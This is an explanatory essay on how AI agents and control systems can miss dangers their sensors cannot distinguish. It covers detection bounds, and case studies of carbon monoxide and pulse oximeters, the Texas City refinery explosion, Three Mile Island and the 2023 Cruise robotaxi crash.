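# Training AI agents to notice failures their sensors cannot register

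## States, observations and the limit on any detector

In control engineering and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on its sensor readings, such as a thermostat, a robot, a driving program, or a person watching a dial. Sensors respond to only part of the world. A good alarm can catch dangers that change that part, but other dangers leave every reading unchanged. Researchers study how an agent can learn that a danger may lie outside what it measures, and when no learning can help.

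A pulse oximeter, the clip that nurses put on a patient's finger, can show 96% oxygen saturation for both a healthy person and one badly poisoned by carbon monoxide, so you can't tell them apart from the reading alone. The clip shines red and infrared light through the skin and infers the oxygen in the blood from the ratio in which the blood absorbs the two colors (Jubran, 2015, *Pulse oximetry*). Two wavelengths can separate only two substances, hemoglobin with oxygen on it and hemoglobin without. Carbon monoxide from a faulty stove also attaches to hemoglobin, and the result absorbs red light much as oxygenated blood does. In a study of 30 people who had carbon monoxide on more than a quarter of their hemoglobin, the oximeter showed an oxygen saturation above 90% in all of them (reported in Fucili and Brauzzi, 2022, *Tips for avoiding common mistakes in out-of-hospital diagnosis of carbon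 monoxide poisoning*).

### The basic terms

The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next, whether or not the agent can measure it. Here it includes the carbon monoxide in the blood and the stove at home. An *observation* is what the sensors deliver at one moment, such as the 96%. The *history* is the sequence of observations and actions so far. The *observation channel*, with its range, coverage and delay, is the fixed route by which the state affects what the agent observes. The delay can matter as much as the range. In one comparison that Jubran cites, the finger clip took 100 seconds to show a fall to 90% after patients under anesthesia stopped breathing.

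*Aliasing* means that two or more states produce the same observation. *Partial observability* means that the current observation does not determine the state. Neither is harmful by itself, since the same action may suit all the states that look alike. A *blind spot* is an observation at which the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one state that could have produced it. If a doctor sends home everyone with a headache and a reading of 96%, that reading is a blind spot.

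The standard mathematical model of an agent that cannot observe the state directly is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates it with a robot in an office building where many corridors look the same. A POMDP specifies the possible states, actions and observations, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each observation given the last action and the state it led to. The agent can keep a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to every state, and update it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. If the model is correct, the belief state contains all the information in the history about the current state.

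"Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains" illustrates how a belief state changes with an example of four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. A step east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west, but the robot stays put if the move would take it off the row. The robot starts with equal belief in the three plain squares. It steps east and does not see the goal, so it gives probability 0.10 to the first square and 0.45 each to the second and fourth. After another step east, still without seeing the goal, it gives these squares probabilities of 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. Although every square it has seen looks the same, the robot has a fair idea of its position because it remembers its actions and knows how they work.

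Memory does not always enable an agent to detect an error. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, compares several machines in which an error can occur unseen. In one, the error leads to a different visible signal two steps later, so anyone who keeps watching will learn of it. In another, the visible signal is the same forever whether or not the error occurred, so no observer can ever diagnose it. In a third, the error always becomes detectable eventually, but the wait has no upper limit, so detection may come too late to prevent harm.

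*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* means raising an alarm when data differ from the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car developed for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, treat the task as telling two distributions apart after training on data from only one of them. Perfect detection is impossible if the two overlap. Even if they don't, the task is not always learnable, because infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite training sample. It becomes learnable under further assumptions, for example that the two distributions are at least a fixed distance apart. But OOD detection responds to unusual observations, and a hidden danger may produce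 only ordinary ones, such as a reading of 96% on a hospital ward.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If an agent is calibrated, about 2% of the cases to which it gives a 2% chance of danger turn out dangerous. An agent can be calibrated without being able to tell cases apart. If 2% of patients are poisoned, a program that outputs "2%" for every patient is perfectly calibrated. *Abstention* is declining to answer or act and reporting that the evidence is insufficient. The monitors in Bollig's lecture notes do this with a third verdict, a question mark, which they give as long as the observations fit both a run that meets the specification and one that breaks it. The *fallback* is what the system does after an alarm, such as stopping, slowing or handing over to a person.

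### Four conditions that people confuse

When a system comes to harm while its readings look normal, the sensor may be broken, in which case repairing it fixes the problem. Hodge and colleagues mention cameras that produce blurred images, and a temperature module that assumes Celsius where the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit.

A sensor can also work perfectly while the danger lies outside its range or coverage, in which case repairing it does not help. Some ambulance crews carry a detector that measures carbon monoxide in the air. As Fucili and Brauzzi point out, someone may have moved the patient or opened the windows before the crew arrives. The detector then correctly measures clean air, even though the patient has been poisoned. The level instrument on the refinery tower at Texas City had the same kind of limit, because it covered only the bottom of the tower.

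A sensor can also measure a stand-in for the quantity that matters. The oximeter measures the absorption of light, which tracks oxygen well until carbon monoxide enters the blood. Better instruments can have the same problem. A blood test measures carbon monoxide on hemoglobin directly, but the doctor wants to know how badly the gas has injured the patient. Fucili and Brauzzi stress that the two correlate poorly and that patients in a coma can have low values. One reason is that the carbon monoxide level falls while the injury remains. On pure oxygen the level halves about every 74 minutes, so a patient who started at 24% would show 6% after about two and a half hours.

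Finally, the software may receive the evidence but fail to use it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, distinguishes a wrong estimate of uncertainty from an accurate warning that the planner does not act on. It also describes an intermediate case, in which the data contain the signal but the model loses it when compressing the history into an internal state. The survey assigns a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong, and adds that a collision alone cannot establish which stage that was.

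Better training can fix software that discards a signal, but it cannot supply a signal that never reached the software. A theorem covers the second case.

### The bound

Let P(h) be the probability of a history h when the situation is dangerous, and Q(h) its probability when the situation is safe. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one set of histories A:

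TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(h) − Q(h)|

It is 0 when danger and safety produce histories with the same probabilities, and 1 when no history can come from both. For continuous readings, an integral replaces the sum. The *detection rate* is the share of dangerous situations in which an alarm sounds, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe situations in which one sounds.

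Describe an alarm by a number a(h) between 0 and 1, the probability that it sounds after history h. An alarm without randomness uses only 0 and 1. The detection rate is then Σ a(h)P(h), the false-alarm rate is Σ a(h)Q(h), and the difference between them is

Σ a(h) [P(h) − Q(h)].

Histories that are more likely under safety contribute negative terms or zero, so leaving them out cannot make the sum smaller. In the terms that remain, a(h) is at most 1, so the sum is at most the total of P(h) − Q(h) over the histories that danger makes more likely. That total is P(A) − Q(A) for the set A of those histories. No other set has a larger gap, since adding a history to A or removing one can only reduce it. The total is therefore the total variation distance, and

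detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV(P, Q).

The ceiling applies however the alarm computes a(h), so a larger network or more training data cannot raise it. Compressing the history first can lower it, because any alarm computed from the summary could also be computed from the full history, but the reverse is not always true.

For example, a sensor might give a low reading in 15% of dangerous situations and 5% of safe ones, and a normal reading otherwise. The distance is then 0.1. An alarm that sounds at every low reading has a false-alarm rate of 5% and catches 15% of the dangers, and by the bound no alarm with that false-alarm rate can catch more. If the distance is 0, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate however the alarm is designed, so the alarm is no better than a guess.

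The best achievable detection rate can be far below the bound, especially when an operator tolerates very few false alarms. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) gives an example from privacy research, where the "alarm" is a test of whether someone's record was in a model's training data. With a distance of 0.10 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the bound permits a detection rate of up to 10.1%, but the best possible test on the pair of distributions in that analysis reaches between 0.22% and 0.24%.

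Safe situations also differ from one another, so a detector can raise false alarms far more often in some of them than its average rate suggests. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies the bound to software that flags student essays as machine-written. Suppose that one honest student in ten writes in a style within distance 0.05 of machine text. A detector that catches 80% of machine-written essays must then flag at least 75% of those students' essays, which amounts to at least 7.5% of essays by all honest students. Garland proposes gathering other evidence, such as drafts or an oral examination.

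Other evidence helps because it changes P and Q. The distance between them depends on the histories, and an agent can sometimes act to produce histories that better distinguish the two cases. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a standard puzzle in which one door hides a tiger and another hides a large reward. The agent can listen for a small penalty, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Before it listens, "tiger on the left" and "tiger on the right" are at distance 0. One listen raises the distance to 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, and three listens raise it to about 0.88 if the errors are independent. The distance must approach 1 for near-certainty. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (2015) proves that a monitor reading a single run of observations can tell two hidden random processes apart with arbitrarily small error only if their distance is exactly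 1.

Listening works because the sound depends on where the tiger is. If every available test gives the same result in both states, repeating the tests adds nothing. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove this for a safety gate, a program that admits or refuses the actions that a controller proposes. Suppose an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Three quantities must then add up to at least 1: the gate's permitted risk of certifying the action in the unsafe state, its chance of refusing the action in the safe state, and the distance between its observations in the two states. With a distance of 0.1 and a permitted risk of 1%, the gate can admit the action at most 11% of the time in the safe state. If the distance is 0 under every possible test, more observations cannot reduce the gate's minimum chance of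 refusing the safe action at a given permitted risk.

### Knowing that a reading is risky

The theorem limits an agent's ability to identify dangerous instances, but safe action is still possible, and Wan and colleagues list three ways to achieve it. Designers can rule out the dangerous state in advance, as a landlord does by replacing every stove with electric heating. The agent can choose an action that is acceptable in both states. Or it can use its fallback whenever it cannot exclude the danger. This last option can have serious drawbacks, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the danger is present.

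Suppose that an undetected danger is present in 2% of the cases that produce a certain reading. Going ahead when there is danger causes a loss of 1,000, while stopping causes a loss of 5 and prevents the harm. The expected loss from going ahead is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, so the agent should stop. Stopping is better whenever the probability of danger is above 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

The agent in this example cannot tell which of the readings are dangerous. Stopping at 100 of them costs 500, of which 490 on average goes to safe cases, and avoids an expected loss of 2,000. This is consistent with the bound, because an alarm that sounds at every such reading has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so the difference is zero. The agent knows that a class of observations is risky, which is also what a learned map of blind spots records. With a perfect test, the agent would stop only in the dangerous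 2% of cases, reducing the average stopping cost from 5 to 0.10 per reading, so the test would be worth up to 4.90 per reading.

The example depends on the 2% figure, which an agent cannot estimate from the sensor alone. If a share π of situations is dangerous, the histories the agent collects follow the mixture πP + (1 − π)Q. When P and Q are identical, this mixture is the same for every π. The agent therefore cannot tell a world in which the reading never hides a danger from one in which it does so 2% of the time, however long it observes.

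A small difference between a sensor's readings in dangerous and safe situations helps an agent only a little. With the sensor that reads low in 15% of dangerous situations and 5% of safe ones, a danger rate of 2% raises the overall share of low readings from 5.0%, the share with no danger, to 5.2%. An agent would need nearly 50,000 independent readings before that difference reached twice its standard error. It would also have to know the 15% and 5% rates already, so somebody must have identified dangerous and safe situations by other means.

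For the oximeter, outside knowledge from the physics of light absorption is enough to show that a reading can be normal despite carbon monoxide in the blood. But measuring how often this happens requires a different instrument. Manufacturers now sell oximeters that use more wavelengths, and *Correlation between Carboxyhemoglobin Levels Measured by Blood Gas Analysis* describes devices with eight. In a study that Fucili and Brauzzi summarize, an emergency department used a portable meter of this type to screen 10,856 patients, whatever their complaint, and found 11 unsuspected cases of poisoning, or about 0.1%. Another study in their review found unrecognized exposure in 3–5% of emergency patients.

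The 0.1% figure is below the example's threshold for stopping, and 3% is far above it, so the choice of population matters more here than any refinement of the oximeter. A doctor needs the share of poisonings among patients with a normal oximeter reading and this patient's circumstances, which neither figure quite gives. That share would be higher if several people in one house had flu symptoms without fever, or if a pet were sick. The portable meter also makes errors. In one comparison that Jubran cites, its limits of agreement with the laboratory ran from about 12 points below to 14 above.

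An estimate can also be right on average but wrong in the cases where the agent uses it. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that planners repeatedly select the plans that look best, so an estimate that is well calibrated over all plans may be poorly calibrated over the selected ones. A record without accidents is also limited evidence that hidden danger is rare. To be 95% confident that the rate of hidden danger is below 0.5%, an agent would need about 600 independent cases, each checked by some means other than the sensor in question, with no danger in any of them.

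## Texas City and Three Mile Island: instruments that could not show the danger

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped liquid into it for about three hours with the outlet shut. During that time the level indicator in the control room fell slowly from about nine feet to about eight, while the real level rose past 140 feet. The tower overflowed, and the liquid formed a vapor cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), draws on control-system records, instrument tests and 370 interviews.

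### The morning of the start-up

The tower was 170 feet tall and 12.5 feet across inside. It separated raffinate, a flammable mixture of hydrocarbons, into a light and a heavy part. In normal operation, liquid collected only in the bottom few feet, and the level transmitter covered only that part, from about 4 to 9 feet above the base. The control-room screen showed the level as a percentage of this five-foot span. An alarm connected to the transmitter sounded at 72%, or 7.6 feet. A separate switch with its own wiring was set at 7.9 feet, or 78%. The tower also had a sight glass, but residue had made it unreadable for years.

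The night crew began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. The first alarm sounded at 3:09 and stayed on throughout the accident. The switch never sounded, probably because its parts were worn and binding. The crew stopped filling at a reading of 99%, which should have meant a level just under 9 feet, but investigators later calculated that it was about 13 feet. The written procedure called for 50%, but operators usually went higher because the level tended to drop during a start-up, and running out of liquid at the bottom could damage the furnace that heated it.

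On the day shift, a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full led the control-room operator to close the valve through which heavy raffinate left the tower. Feed resumed at 9:51 a.m., and the crew lit the first burners a few minutes later. The level reading started at 97% and fell, as the operator expected it to while the tower heated up. The operator thought the level was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range.

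The transmitter and the switch contradicted each other. The transmitter showed more than 78% for most of the morning, and the switch should have sounded at 78% but stayed silent. Its silence seemed to confirm that the level had dropped. The crew did not know the switch's set point, which appeared in neither the procedure nor the training materials.

The pressure gauge did respond to the hidden liquid. At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower reached 33 pounds per square inch, because the rising liquid was compressing the gas above it. The crew blamed overheating at the bottom, which had caused high pressure in earlier start-ups. They vented gas and reduced the fuel to the furnace, and the operator began to open the outlet.

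Liquid started to leave the tower at 12:59. The hot liquid passed through a heat exchanger on its way out and warmed the incoming feed, so the tower's contents expanded faster than they drained. The tower overflowed at 1:14. Opening the outlet was the right response to a high level, but it needed to happen much earlier.

### Why the reading fell while the tower filled

The transmitter was of the displacer type. A heavy cylinder hangs in the liquid, and the instrument measures how much of its weight the liquid supports. By Archimedes' principle, the upward force equals the weight of the liquid that the cylinder pushes aside:

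force = density × g × cross-section of the cylinder × submerged length

While the liquid's surface is between the bottom and top of the cylinder, the submerged length rises with the level, so the force is a good measure of the level. Once the liquid covers the top, the submerged length stops changing and the force depends only on the liquid's density, so adding another hundred feet of liquid does not change the force.

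Liquids become less dense as they warm. Investigators tested the transmitter with three liquids and found that, when submerged, it would read 100% in a liquid 0.705 times as dense as water. The raffinate's density relative to water was about 0.67 when cold and about 0.55 at 300°F, the temperature at the base of the tower when it overflowed. Since the force is proportional to density, the submerged instrument should have read 0.55/0.705, or 78%, in the hot liquid. The screen showed 78% at 1:04 p.m., when the real level was 158 feet. For three hours the transmitter's reading had in effect depended on the liquid's temperature rather than its level.

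A reading of 78% could therefore come from about 8 feet of cold liquid or from 158 feet of hot liquid, which is a case of aliasing. With the liquid at 300°F, the reading could not exceed 78% no matter how full the tower was.

Two of the conditions from the previous section were present together. Technicians had not calibrated the transmitter for the hot raffinate, and its data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower handled a different liquid. The dangerous liquid levels were also above the transmitter's range. With correct calibration, the reading would have stayed at or above 100%, and the operator would not have seen a reassuring fall. But the reading still would not have shown whether the tower held 10 feet of liquid or 150.

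### What the flow meters implied

The operator could have estimated the level without any level gauge, from the amount of liquid that had gone in and the amount that had come out. Engineers call this a mass balance. At 10:10 a.m. the feed was 20,000 barrels a day. A barrel is 42 gallons, or 5.61 cubic feet, so about 4,680 cubic feet entered the tower every hour. The tower's cross-section was π × 6.25², or 122.7 square feet. With the outlet shut, the level would rise by

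4,680 / 122.7 ≈ 38 feet per hour.

The figures in the last column of the table are calculated from 13 feet at 9:51 a.m., assuming that the feed stayed constant. The final row also assumes that inflow and outflow roughly cancelled after 12:59.

| Time | Level on the screen | Level calculated by investigators | Simple mass balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 ft (93%) | 67 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 ft (88%) | 98 ft | 89 ft |
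| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 ft (80%) | 140 ft | 122 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 ft (78%) | 158 ft | 133 ft |

The simple estimate is too low mainly because it ignores heating. The investigators' balance, which used the recorded flows, gave 143 feet of cold liquid just before the overflow and 161 feet after thermal expansion. Both figures are so far above 8 feet that the difference between them hardly matters.

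The flow meter on the outlet was also faulty, showing 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower when there was probably no flow. But even an operator who believed it would have calculated a rise of 30 feet per hour, and a level of about 108 feet by 12:59. At that rate the level would have risen by the transmitter's entire span every ten minutes, so the flow readings contradicted the level on the screen almost as soon as the feed began.

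The operator knew that the outlet valve was shut, but one control-room screen showed the feed entering the unit and another showed the product leaving it, and neither calculated the balance. The start-up procedure did not require the calculation or explain how to do it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007), the slides from the public meeting on its findings, recommends that BP's control systems clearly show the material balance. British investigators had recommended much the same to their own refining industry after an overfilled tower caused an explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994.

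A mass balance can also be wrong, because it accumulates errors in the flow measurements. If the feed meter read 1% too low, the calculated level would drift by 0.38 feet per hour, and after 13 hours the error would equal the transmitter's whole span. The method is therefore useful over a few hours of filling but not over weeks of steady operation, unless something regularly resets it.

It must also account for every route out of the tower, since about 40% of the feed leaves at the top as vapor once distillation begins. And it relies on meters that may also fail. At Milford Haven, the indicators for the level, the outlet valve's position and the outflow were all inaccurate.

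### Residuals and faults that leave none

Most engineering methods for detecting faults are based on comparing a sensor's reading with a prediction from a model or other sensors. The difference is called a *residual*. At 11:16 a.m. the transmitter read 8.65 feet and the mass balance predicted 67, so the residual was about −58 feet. Because meters are never exact, even a healthy system produces small residuals, so an alarm needs a threshold. The false outflow reading was equivalent to about 8 feet of level per hour. A threshold of 10 feet per hour would have tolerated that error and still caught the discrepancy of 30.

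A smaller residual had appeared before the feed resumed. At 9:40 a.m. the operator opened the outlet for three minutes, and the meter showed 12,000 barrels a day leaving. That flow should have lowered the level by 1.1 feet, or 23 percentage points on the screen. Even if the meter was already reading 4,300 barrels a day too high, as it did once the valve closed, the level should have dropped about 15 points. Yet the reading fell only two points, from 99% at the end of the night's filling to 97% when circulation began. A level inside the transmitter's range would have fallen much further. The operator did not mean this as a test, but engineers sometimes disturb a system on purpose to check its sensors.

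Some faults produce no residual at all. Control theory describes them with a linear model, in which x is the state, u the known inputs, y the sensor readings, and f the fault, which is zero when everything works:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + E f(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + D u(t) + F f(t)

The matrices A to F describe how the parts of the system affect one another. A fault is *undetectable* if some fault-free run of the system, with the same inputs but possibly a different starting state, would produce exactly the same readings at every moment. Let e(t) be the difference between the states in the two runs. Subtracting one set of equations from the other gives

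e(t+1) = A e(t) + E f(t)

0 = C e(t) + F f(t)

A fault is therefore undetectable if it can occur with a difference in the state, even a growing difference, while the difference in the readings stays at zero. The inputs have dropped out of these equations, so no choice of inputs can expose a fault that follows a fixed course. This doesn't apply to a frozen sensor, because its error changes with the inputs.

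A simplified version of the tower needs only two state variables, the level h and the outflow w. Let time run in steps of ten minutes, measure both flows in feet of level per step, and assume that the outflow is constant but unmeasured:

h(t+1) = h(t) + u(t) − w(t)

w(t+1) = w(t)

y(t) = h(t) + f(t)

Suppose the feed u is 6 feet per step and nothing leaves. The level goes 10, 16, 22, 28, while a faulty transmitter reads 9.0, 8.9, 8.8, 8.7. A working transmitter would give the same readings in a tower that started at 9 feet and had 6.1 feet flowing out per step. No analysis of the transmitter's output can separate the two cases, and the operator at Texas City interpreted the screen roughly as the second. In this model, the undetectable faults are those of the form f(t) = a + bt, a constant error plus a steady drift. If the outflow could vary freely, every fault would be undetectable.

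If a meter also measures w, the two runs must have the same outflow, so the drift b must be zero. Only a constant error a remains undetectable. Flow meters can show that a level reading is moving in the wrong direction, but they cannot show that it has always been four feet too low unless someone knows the starting level. The night crew knew it, because they began with an empty tower.

A second kind of level measurement would also remove the constant error. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's list of possible additions includes an instrument that measures the pressure difference between two heights in the tower. If the liquid is 0.6 times as dense as water, 158 feet of it adds about 41 pounds per square inch at the base, and 7.9 feet adds about 2.

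A fault counts as undetectable if a fault-free run could look the same, however rarely that happens. If such runs are very rare, an alarm that uses probabilities can still do better than guessing. In the terms of the previous section, the total variation distance between dangerous and safe histories would be above zero. At Texas City, the size of that distance depended on what ordinary start-ups looked like.

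### Learning from earlier start-ups

BP had computer records of 19 start-ups of the tower between April 2000 and March 2005, including the fatal one. In 15 of them the liquid rose above the transmitter's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The level passed the high alarm's set point 65 times, and the tower ran for more than 50 hours with that alarm on. Only one start-up kept both the level within the transmitter's range and the pressure within its alarm limits. By some measures the fatal start-up was milder than usual. Its temperature rose by 73°F per hour, above the procedure's limit of 50°F, but in most start-ups it rose by more than 100°F per hour.

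A detector trained on the transmitter's readings from the 18 earlier start-ups to raise an alarm at anything unfamiliar would probably have stayed silent on March 23, since operators expected a reading near the top of the range followed by a fall. An alarm for any level above the range would have sounded, but it would also have done so in 14 of the 18 earlier start-ups (78%). Automatically cutting off the feed at the 72% alarm would have prevented the accident, but it would also have interrupted many other start-ups.

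Whether those 14 alarms would have been false depends on how one classifies the start-ups. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted in its slides that nobody at the refinery had considered any of them abnormal or investigated them. The investigators called them near misses in the final report, because overfilling becomes much easier once the level is out of range. A detector trained with the refinery's labels would have learned that a level above the range is normal, while one trained with the investigators' labels could have learned that it is a warning. The readings are the same in both cases, and the labels have to come from someone who understands how the tower works.

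A detector might have done better if it had used the flows as well as the level. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board determined that the liquid had not risen as high in any earlier start-up, so the level calculated from a mass balance would have been the highest yet. But 18 earlier start-ups is a small sample. If start-ups vary at random, the next ordinary one has a 1 in 19 chance of exceeding all 18, so an alarm set at the previous maximum would have a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The tower's dimensions give a better limit and require no examples, since liquid must not come near the top of a 170-foot tower.

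In 1994, a blockage caused another tower in the same unit, 115 feet tall, to fill up while its level indicator stayed at 91%. Yet a 1998 hazard analysis did not address that accident, and a safety review of the relief system concluded that overfilling the raffinate tower was not a credible scenario because it had a level transmitter and an alarm. Nine months after the explosion, BP overfilled another tower at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, where a newly installed level transmitter had failed while the outlet was closed.

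### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979. It involved two indirect measurements: a light that showed whether the control system had signaled a valve to close, rather than whether the valve had closed, and the water level in a tank some distance from the reactor core. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures, but it also blamed poor training and confusing procedures for the operators' mistakes.

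The reactor kept its cooling water liquid at around 600°F by holding it under high pressure. A tank called the pressurizer, which contained water with steam above it, controlled the pressure. In normal operation this was the only place in the cooling system that contained steam, so if there was water in the pressurizer, the rest of the system, including the reactor core, had to be full. Operators relied on this rule because the plant had no gauge for the water level in the core.

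At Three Mile Island, a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened when the pressure rose, as it should have, and then stuck open. The light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. In the linear model, the light depends on the input u and not on the state x, so it could reveal a missing command but not that the valve had stayed open after the command was sent.

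Water and steam escaped through the open valve for more than two hours. As the pressure fell, water began to boil elsewhere in the cooling system. The steam took up space and pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the total amount of water fell. As at Texas City, the level reading moved in the opposite direction from the actual amount of liquid.

Emergency pumps had started automatically. The operators had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure. When they saw the level rise, they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was then out of water for long periods, and temperatures in the upper part of the fuel may have exceeded 4,000°F. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, leaving the pumps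 at full flow would have prevented the core damage even with the valve stuck open.

Unlike the Texas City crew, the Three Mile Island operators had several other readings that pointed to the problem. BTW Media lists an unusually hot drain pipe behind the valve, rising radiation in the containment building, water collecting in the building's sump, and falling pressure in the cooling system. Since the light appeared to rule out an open valve, the operators looked for other explanations. A small leak had kept the drain pipe hot before the accident, so the heat seemed normal, much as an out-of-range level did at Texas City.

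The design of the control room made it harder to put the evidence together. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The alarm printer ran more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. Several instruments went off scale because their designers had not intended them to track an accident.

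A rising pressurizer level together with falling pressure was much more informative than either reading alone, and engineers already knew about this pattern. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The level rose as the pressure fell there too, and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. No serious harm followed, because the reactor was at only 9% power and the crew closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

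A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, independently analyzed the same pattern. They needed only one incident and some physics to identify the danger, but nobody passed clear instructions on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to install instruments that directly show the position of relief valves, and a meter that shows how far the cooling water is from boiling. This margin is a residual calculated from temperature and pressure. At the reactor's normal pressure of around 2,200 pounds per square inch, water boils near 650°F, so water at 580°F has a margin of about 70°F. If the pressure falls to 1,300 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 577°F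 and the margin is gone.

Operators could have worked this out in 1979 from existing gauges and a table of boiling points. The meter calculates it continuously and responds to the loss of pressure even while the pressurizer looks full. But it cannot measure how much water is left once boiling has begun, so the regulator also required instruments that track the water level in the reactor vessel.

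## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian under it

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent looked for the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

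Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Several of the car's sensors registered signs of a person underneath, but the software did not recognize them.

### From the first collision to the final stop

The robotaxi was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars started across the intersection. On the far side, a pedestrian crossing against the signal walked through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The robotaxi's software tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's own path, not whether they would hit each other.

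The Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 22 mph, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The pedestrian tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof and landed face down in front of the robotaxi 0.78 seconds before the second impact. By then the robotaxi's software was tracking the pedestrian only intermittently, and it last classified them correctly 0.3 seconds before impact. It still detected that something occupied the road ahead and began to brake, but this slowed the robotaxi only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

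After the impact, the software used the pedestrian's position, tracked just beforehand, to work out which part of the car had made contact. At that range, the car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidars, the laser scanners that measure distances to objects. They detected only a raised leg, bent toward the next lane, so the software placed the pedestrian beside the car and recorded a side impact.

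The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact and to pull over in the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map put the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the position. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then started moving again 0.05 seconds later and reached 7.7 mph.

The pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet, according to Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. It ended early because one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg. The software mistook the difference between the wheels' speeds for a failed wheel-speed sensor, and its fallback for that fault was to stop the car.

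### What the sensors registered

| Time from impact | What the sensors registered | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hitting the pedestrian | Kept driving at about the same speed |
| −0.3 to 0 s | Something in the road ahead, but mostly just a leg in the lidars' view | Braked, then placed the pedestrian beside the car |
| 0.23 s | Anti-lock brakes acting as the left front wheel ran over the pedestrian | Kept to its decision to pull over |
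| 0 to 8.8 s | Feet and lower legs in the wide-angle left camera | Detected the legs briefly, but did not classify or track them |
| 3.8 s | Traction control acting as the pedestrian resisted the car's motion | Continued the pull-over |
| 5.8 s | The left rear wheel out of step with the others | Diagnosed a fault and began to stop |

At the moment of impact, the lidar readings were close to a case of aliasing, in which different situations produce the same sensor data. A leg pointing toward the next lane could belong to a person standing beside the car or lying in front of it. The problem was the lidars' limited coverage, so repairing or recalibrating them would not have helped.

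The full sensor record was much less ambiguous. Let P be the distribution of sensor records when a person is under the car, and Q the distribution after a light contact with someone at the side. A light contact would rarely make a wheel climb over something, leave a pair of legs next to the rear wheel and then hold the car back, so the total variation distance between P and Q was probably large. The sensors had mostly registered the danger, but the software chose its response from only a small summary of the record, the pedestrian's last tracked position, in which the two cases looked much the same.

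A detector might not have found the legs easily. Investigators who know what happened can pick them out on video, but a program has to recognize a rare sight without mistaking bags and shadows for people. Exponent did not publish a test of how well a program could do this. False alarms matter less if the program looks for legs only after a collision.

In Luu's notes, Cruise's chief legal officer is quoted as saying that California's Department of Motor Vehicles was mainly concerned that the car had not distinguished a person from another object underneath it. Exponent's analysis points to a different problem, which is that Cruise had not programmed the car to be cautious when it did not know where the person was. Failing to recognize the pedestrian made no difference to the car's response, because after a collision the software cautiously treated everything except vehicles as if it were a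 person.

### Remembering a person who has left view

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the software should not have lost track of a pedestrian whom another car had just hit a few feet away. He calls this failure the "vanishing pedestrian" problem. A person who was in front of the car a moment ago must still be nearby.

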